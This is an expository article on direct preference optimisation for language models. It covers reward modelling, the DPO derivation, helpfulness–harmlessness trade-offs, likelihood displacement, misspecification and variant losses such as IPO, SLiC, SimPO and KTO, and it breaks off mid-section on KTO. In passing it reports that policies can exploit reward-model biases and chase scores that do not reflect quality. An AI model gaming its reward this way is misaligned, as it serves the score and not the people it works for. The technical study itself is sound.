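# Direct preference optimisation and the limits of training a language model toward one preference ordering

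## Preference data, reward and trade-offs: the background

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Developers use it late in training, when the model can already write fluent text, to shape how it answers users. Critics object that a single mark per pair drives the model toward one fixed balance between the qualities people want from it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual list of these qualities, which are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

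Suppose a user asks an assistant for a particular person's email address. One response supplies it, and another declines because sharing contact details could invade that person's privacy. Supplying the address is more helpful and declining is safer, but a labeller can mark only one response as better. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran a request of this kind through three automatic scorers. The scorer trained for harmlessness rated a refusal higher, and the one trained for helpfulness rated an informative answer higher. A scorer trained for both also rated the informative answer higher, but gave it a lower score than the helpfulness scorer did.

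### From demonstrations to labelled pairs

A language model first learns to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of an untuned Llama model asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with calendar trivia and scraps of web pages. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and developers train the model to predict those responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for much later work.

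Demonstrations give the model text to imitate but no examples of what to avoid. Comparisons supply both, and most people find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one. To make a pairwise label, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The chosen response is called preferred and the other dispreferred. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt.

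The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons were labelled by only one person to limit costs. Some disagreement comes from carelessness or taste, but some arises because, as in the email problem, two careful people can weigh help against harm differently. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers how to weigh them, but gave different instructions for training and evaluation. Labellers were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

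One option is to ask labellers about each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the law. This is a conflicting pair, meaning that the response that is better on one quality is worse on another. Labellers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall label. This modest gap is what we would expect if some of the noise in single labels comes from people weighing the qualities differently.

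### From pairs to a reward

To turn verdicts into numbers, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, here called its reward and written r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

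The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so labellers should pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the result, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give about 73. DPO depends on this property.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and produces one number. Writing x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one, the training loss for a pair is

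−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had seen 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other about as often, so fitting the same kind of label more closely could have improved the models only a little.

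It is less settled whether one such network can learn to judge two qualities at once. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of conversations at the AI company Anthropic. In one, labellers chose the more helpful response; in the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they systematically picked the wrong response. Training on a mixture of the two sets fixed most of this, and larger models did better on both sets together.

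Tanwar and Atanasova returned to the same data with 54 reward models built on small language models, and found more interference. The mixed model correctly scored only 57% of the helpfulness test items and 62% of the harmlessness test items that at least one single-quality model had scored correctly. This is a strict standard, because at least one of two single-quality models with opposite leanings will be right on nearly every two-way comparison. Some of the interference may also come from the small models' limited capacity, since Bai and colleagues' largest models had 52 billion parameters.

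### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution, written π, over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and this reinforcement learning stage together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

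The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a policy that chases it without restraint tends to end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. In practice this is the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. The policy is trained to maximise

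average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and the average runs over responses that the policy itself writes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), again over the policy's own responses. The setting β says how costly the movement is. Take a response that the policy has made three times as likely as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so with β at 0.1 the response carries a charge of 0.11 units of reward, and with β at 1 a charge of 1.1. A large β keeps the policy close to home.

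Moving further from the initial model also brings diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from that model, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

DPO optimises the same objective, including β, but adjusts the policy directly on the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each method is now only part of a model's later training. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of the book, groups both under "preference fine-tuning", which is used alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Most innovation is now in training on the checkable tasks. Developers still use preferences to train tone, style and the other qualities that no program can verify.

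### Offline and online training

Standard DPO differs from RLHF mainly in where the training responses come from. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Online training instead samples new pairs from the current policy, so the feedback applies to what the model now writes. RLHF is also online, but it samples and scores single responses rather than pairs. Bai and colleagues also collected new human comparisons, giving labellers updated models roughly every week and retraining on the results.

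DPO in its original form is offline. It can learn from pairs that another model wrote, an advantage that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, and it needs no judge during training. But the pairs may include responses the policy would never produce and miss those it would. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adopts a middle course by generating a batch of responses from the current model before training begins, labelling them, and mixing them with older data.

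Theory favours training on fresh samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves an exponential gap in overhead between online DPO and any offline learner that samples only from the starting policy. But offline DPO did better in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages in which one external reward model labelled the data for both versions. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 by step 200 and held it, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of its baseline. The paper's explanation is that the policy can exploit the reward model's biases when its outputs are scored during training, whereas a fixed data set is scored only once. This is one comparison, but it suggests that the quality of the labelling limits how well online training can work.

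### Several objectives at once

An objective is one quality by which people judge responses, such as helpfulness or brevity. If each objective has its own reward, something must combine them before the policy can maximise anything. The standard answer, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out for language models, is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum:

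r(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + …

The objective weights w₁, w₂ and so on are non-negative and sum to one. The combined reward replaces the single reward in the RLHF objective, and the rest of the training procedure stays the same, which accounts for much of the approach's appeal.

With invented scores for the earlier email address example, supplying the address earns 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while declining earns −1 and 2. If both weights are 0.5, supplying the address wins by 1 to 0.5. If the weight on harmlessness rises to 0.8 and the weight on helpfulness falls to 0.2, declining wins by 1.4 to −0.2, even though the rewards are the same. Somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which policy is best.

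To compare the resulting models without first agreeing on weights, researchers ask which of them are dominated. A model is dominated if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Here are four imaginary models, scored out of ten:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score with equal weights | On the Pareto front? |
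|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | No: model 2 beats it on both |

Nobody who cares only about these two scores should want model 4. Between the other three the choice depends on what one values.

The table also illustrates two weaknesses of the weighted sum that *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes. First, models 1 and 3 get the same combined score at equal weights, although they behave very differently. Second, no choice of weights ranks model 2 first, although it is on the front, because model 1 or model 3 always scores at least 5.5. This happens when the front is concave, sagging inward between its ends, so how much it matters in practice depends on whether real fronts have that shape. Serving models 1 and 3 to alternate users would average 5.5 on both objectives, but each user would still get a lopsided assistant.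 The weighted sum remains common despite these limits. *SURF* (2026), for example, builds on it by trying to choose weights that spread models evenly along the front.

### What "alignment tax" means

Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase "alignment tax" for a loss of general ability. After RLHF, their models did worse than the original GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into training reversed most of the loss, which raising the penalty for drift had failed to do. Bai and colleagues found such losses only in their smaller models, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the term in this older sense, sometimes as "safety tax".

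Work on competing objectives has changed the meaning of "alignment tax". In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) use the term for a gain on one objective, such as harmlessness, that comes with a loss on another, such as helpfulness. They credit the term to Ouyang and colleagues, who meant something else by it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) likewise uses it for a trade-off among safety, fluency and helpfulness in Hausa. This newer sense is the relevant one for DPO, and the Pareto front makes it precise. Going from model 2 to model 1 in the table adds four points of helpfulness but loses three of harmlessness, which is a tax in this sense. Going from model 4 to model 2 lowers neither score. When a model gains on one objective and loses on another, the loss may therefore be unavoidable, or the model may be badly trained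 and short of the front.

### Three senses of "one direction"

Guo and colleagues call most existing alignment methods, DPO among them, "unidirectional". The word can carry three different complaints:

- **One ordering per pair:** each label ranks two responses in a single order, so the data fix one balance between objectives.
- **A gap that only widens:** the DPO update pushes the preferred and dispreferred responses apart, without settling what happens to the probability of either.
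- **Opposed pulls on shared parameters:** a change to the network that serves one objective can undo what another needs.

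## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the exact analytical solution to the RLHF objective, which gives one best policy for each reward function. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the labelled pairs and calculate the rewards from its probabilities.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss

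RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over the responses that the policy writes. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to make as small as possible, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm. The expression then compares the policy with π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference model's distribution with the high-reward responses scaled up.

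Those scaled-up numbers do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, written Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no effect on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, but the reference model writes A 25% of the time and B 75%. With β = 1, the scaled-up numbers are 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85 for A and 0.75 × e ≈ 2.04 for B. Dividing each by their total, 3.89, shows that the best policy writes A about 48% of the time and B about 52%. B stays slightly ahead because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the extra reward. If β is 0.5, the penalty is weaker and A rises to 71%.

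For a real language model nobody can calculate Z(x), because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The formula still contains Z(x), but Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. In the example, the log ratios are 0.64 for A and −0.36 for B, and log Z is 1.36. Adding log Z to each log ratio recovers the rewards of 2 and 1, but the difference is 1 with or without it.

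The last step is to replace π*, which nobody knows, with the policy π in training, and to choose the parameters that make the recorded labels most likely. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, so the loss is −log σ(margin). This is the reward-model loss from the previous section, with implicit rewards in place of a separate network's scores.

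Computing the loss for a pair takes four numbers: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Liu and colleagues set out, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Neither model has to generate any text during training.

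### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the policy's parameters:

−β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the preferred response and the second lowers that of the dispreferred one. Both terms are weighted by σ(−margin).

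Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, and one with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05. Most of the training effort therefore goes to pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order.

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x) without the weight. The resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over when asked to summarise Reddit posts. A log-probability has no lower limit, so unweighted training keeps pushing down the log-probability of the dispreferred response indefinitely.

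The gradient of the DPO loss for each label shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero. If many people label the same pair and 73% choose the same response, the average loss is lowest when the margin in favour of that response is 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Usually a pair has only one label, and the loss then keeps falling however large the margin becomes. A later method, IPO, addresses this by setting a finite target for the margin.

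An example shows what the loss does not determine. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred one −18.

| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, dispreferred | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training | −22 | −30 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
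| Another possible result | −15 | −23 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

In the second row the loss has more than halved, yet the preferred response has become about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The margin grew because the dispreferred response fell much further, by a factor of about 160,000. Researchers call this outcome likelihood displacement. In the third row the loss is the same as in the second, but the preferred response is about 150 times more likely than before. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so it does not determine whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely.

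### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

*Direct Preference Optimization* treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same labels and lead to the same best policy. The paper's main theorem is that, if β is positive and the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero, every reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A policy used in place of a reward model can therefore represent any preferences that Bradley–Terry allows.

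This shows that a suitable policy exists, but training may not find it. DPO finds the best policy under people's true reward only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs are numerous and varied enough to determine the reward, the network can represent π*, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

DPO and RLHF can reach the same solutions even when there is too little data to learn the true preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this holds for any number of pairs if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, both stages of RLHF reach their exact optimum, and the policy can represent that optimum. Under these conditions, poor data leads both methods to make the same mistakes.

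### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their RLHF runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review with a positive sentiment. A pretrained sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set of four. They then made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and measured reward and divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version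 of PPO trained on the classifier's scores, so PPO's disadvantage cannot have come only from a badly learned reward model.

The summarisation experiment started with a GPT-J model already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57% when each model always picked its most likely next token. PPO did much worse when sampling was more random, but DPO did not. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

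The summarisation result depends somewhat on the judge. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but only 47% when it didn't. The researchers used the conciseness prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's.

The third task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the data set's preferred responses. It did about as well as, or better than, sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment did not properly test DPO against PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available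 PPO model to beat the untuned Pythia. They used the best of 128 as a rough substitute.

The dialogue test also did not measure the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The labels covered both, but GPT-4 was asked only which response was more helpful, so a model that had become more helpful and less safe could have scored well.

### When training recovers the right order

A policy can put two responses in "the right order" by making the preferred one more likely than the dispreferred one, or merely by making it more likely relative to the dispreferred one than it was under the reference model. The guarantees for DPO concern the second, weaker sense.

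Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, made that version precise. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often the policy shifts the ratio between two responses toward the one people prefer. They then use standard results about the logistic loss, which DPO uses, to show that a predictor with the lowest possible average loss over the whole population of comparisons gets the direction right for almost every pair on which people have a majority preference.

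When the average loss is above that lowest possible value, the shortfall in accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss). An excess of 0.005 limits the shortfall to 10 percentage points, and an excess of 0.02 limits it to 20. The bound is loose, but it means that driving the average loss to its minimum also drives this kind of accuracy to its maximum. The average has to be over the population, because a model could reach a low loss on the training pairs alone by memorising them.

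Wills and colleagues make clear that this does not show the policy writes better responses. Both results in the worked example count as correct, including the one in which the preferred response loses probability. A policy can also score perfectly while favouring the dispreferred response. In the worked pair, the reference model is about seven times more likely to produce the dispreferred response than the preferred one. DPO reverses that order only when the margin exceeds 0.2, which corresponds to a loss below about 0.598. If the log-probabilities had started 30 apart instead of 2, the margin would have to exceed 3, which corresponds to a loss below about 0.049.

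*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that reference models rank many pairs wrongly and that DPO rarely corrects them. Many leading models of the time fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation of the objective would have given them. DPO may fail to correct these pairs because every pair starts training with the same gradient weight of 0.5, so pairs that the reference model ranks badly wrong get no more weight than those it ranks correctly.

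Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from such pairs in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. For this to hold, the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response must not be lower than for the rejected one by more than the difference in reward divided by β.

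This condition is a useful test of whether the final order will be right, but the equivalence does not depend on it, because Z(x) cancels regardless of which response is ahead. In the earlier example with A at 48% and B at 52%, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, and that optimum ranks the two responses wrongly. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also favours the dispreferred response in such cases. The wrong ranking comes from the objective that both methods share, which trades reward against distance from the reference model.

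Their remedy adds a bonus to that objective for making preferred responses more likely than dispreferred ones. In the loss, this subtracts a set amount from each pair's margin, so training pushes the two responses apart harder and for longer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, compared with 28.9% when trained with ordinary DPO.

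### Preferences that no single score can express

The guarantee about relative order applies to a predictor that can give any answer for any pair. DPO is more restricted because it gives each response one implicit reward and compares responses by subtracting their rewards, so the differences must add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the rewards for A and B differ by 1. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, the rewards for A and C must differ by 2, and people should choose A over C 88% of the time.

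Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and A over C each 73% of the time. These preferences fit the ranking A, B, C, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages under the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Here these are 1, 1 and −1, so the total is 1, whereas under Bradley–Terry it would be 0. They call the average of the squared totals across triples the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

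A bigger network does not help with this. Wills and colleagues split the lowest loss that DPO can reach into a part that shrinks as the network grows and a part that depends only on the triangle-curl. As long as the preferences and the model's predictions stay away from complete certainty, a positive triangle-curl sets a lower bound on the loss at any network size. Training on a finite number of pairs also adds estimation error, which more data reduces but a larger network can increase.

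How much harm the floor does depends on the case. With the percentages above, the best-fitting rewards still rank A first and C last, and only the strength of the preferences is wrong. If C beat A instead, any set of rewards would misorder or tie at least one of the three pairs. The proofs cover simple feed-forward networks that score responses, not the transformers that developers train, so they don't estimate the size of the effect in a real model.

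### Policies that cannot express the reward

DPO can also go wrong when people's preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly but the policy is too limited to match them. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then settles on the closest reward function the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

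Their example has three responses, which we can call Best, Middle and Worst, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ) for Best, e^θ for Middle and 1 for Worst. At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ correctly favours Middle over Worst but also wrongly favours Middle over Best.

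Suppose that nearly all the labelled pairs compare Middle with Worst. DPO raises θ until their implicit rewards differ by 1, as the true rewards do. With β = 1, this happens at about θ = 1. Middle then has a probability of 67%, Worst 24% and Best only 9%, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85, even though the labels are clean and unlimited and the optimisation is exact. RLHF with the correct rewards would have lowered θ instead, and so would DPO if the data had contained equal numbers of all three comparisons.

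A real language model has billions of parameters and can fit most individual pairs, so a failure this stark is unlikely. But it still has far fewer parameters than possible responses, and a change that improves the fit to one comparison will affect others. When comparisons conflict, which one the policy fits depends partly on how often each kind appears in the data.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for every response in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so that it no longer distorts the policy's own parameters. The theory holds for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference model. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and evaluated it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1%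 after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This large gain is encouraging, but a benchmark score cannot confirm that misspecification limited DPO.

A weak policy is only one of the possible cases, because a reward model can be too limited as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method does better with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

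| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

In the bottom-left case, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO can end up with a worse one. Sampling new pairs from the current policy does not always bring DPO level with RLHF. In the top-right case, DPO does better because it skips the faulty reward model. Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, and the results matched. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last part.

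When data is limited, the methods can perform differently even if both models are flexible enough. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy has to use the same information to choose every token, which requires predicting how each partial response is likely to end. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n labelled pairs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, these rates are roughly 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

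The faster rate requires an estimator that takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee for the practical alternative is weaker than DPO's once the data set is large. The experiments still agree with the theory for small data sets. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies from the same GPT-2-large model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the reward models did better than the policies as the number of pairs fell.

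Swamy and colleagues reach a similar explanation for why RLHF has often beaten offline DPO in later comparisons, contrary to the original experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise, using the DPO loss for both the online and offline versions so that a difference in optimiser could not explain the results. The best-supported explanation was that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. The reward model learns the simpler task from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward. This advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing.

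## Other offline losses and how far each one separates a pair

DPO never quite stops pushing a pair's two responses apart, even when their implicit rewards are already in the right order. Researchers have proposed many other losses for the same kind of fixed data. Some stop pushing at a set distance, some measure the distance differently, and one doesn't use pairs.

### Unanimous labels and infinite margins

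If everyone who compares responses A and B chooses A, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in rewards. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which is then infinite for any β, so the policy never produces B. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that the KL penalty gradually weakens as preferences approach unanimity.

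The labels for a pair are often unanimous even though people rarely are. If 80% of people would choose A, three labellers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most pairs get only one labeller, so their labels are unanimous by definition.

In a toy experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on three responses, with one label for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 updates, the policy chose A almost exclusively at every β they tried. Training runs on real language models stop well before this point, and in those runs β still affects how far the policy moves. RLHF has some extra protection because developers rarely train a reward model until its scores become extreme, so the penalty only has to counter finite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

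*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes an extreme case that is relevant to the complaint about a fixed balance. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even when some people would have chosen another. If 60% of people want one answer to a prompt and 40% want a different one, the policy never gives the second answer.

### IPO and its finite target

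Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the use of log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise a response's average log-odds of beating a comparison response. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. The second improvement therefore counts nearly six times as much, although few users would notice it.

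Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability of winning itself, less the usual penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so no label can justify an infinite margin. In the form that the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, the loss for a pair is

(margin − ½)²

Training pushes the responses apart until the margin is ½, and pulls them back together if it goes beyond that. When several people label the same pair, the best margin depends on how many of them choose A:

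| Share choosing A | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

This means β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, so a margin of ½ allows a change of 0.5/β. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and everyone prefers A, the best IPO policy writes A 51% of the time when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. Under DPO the figure is 100% in all three cases.

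A finite target can also be too small. In the pair worked through earlier, the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response was 2 higher than for the preferred one. With β at 0.1, IPO shifts the difference by 5, and the preferred response becomes more likely. With β at 1, it shifts the difference by only 0.5, and the loss reaches zero while the dispreferred response is still about 4.5 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a perfect IPO loss leaves a pair in the wrong order whenever the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response is higher by more than 1/(2β).

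### SLiC, SimPO and KTO

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and then stays flat. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human preferences with the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first term pushes at full strength until the preferred response's log-probability is δ above the other's, and then stops. It compares the policy's own probabilities, so when a pair satisfies it, the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the other. With δ at 1, the value used in the experiments, the preferred response must be at least about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a good response y_ref, with weight λ, and it replaces the KL penalty.

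Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a scale factor s. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

−log σ( (s/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (s/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

The setting γ is how far the preferred response should lead. Say the preferred response has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −72, and the other has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. Their averages per token are −1.2 and −1.5, so with s at 2 the preferred response leads by 0.6. The pair is in the right order, but it still gets a weight of 0.60 if γ is 1, compared with 0.35 if γ is 0. As in DPO, the weight shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

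When Meng and colleagues raised the target margin γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and an automatic judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory by about 10%. The policy still stayed fairly close to its starting point, which Meng and colleagues credit partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They warn that without a penalty for moving away from that point, the policy could in principle reach a low loss and degenerate.

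Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss, which in terms of the implicit reward r̂ is

λ_D (1 − σ(r̂ − z)) for a thumbs-up, and λ_U (1 − σ(z − r̂)) for a thumbs-down

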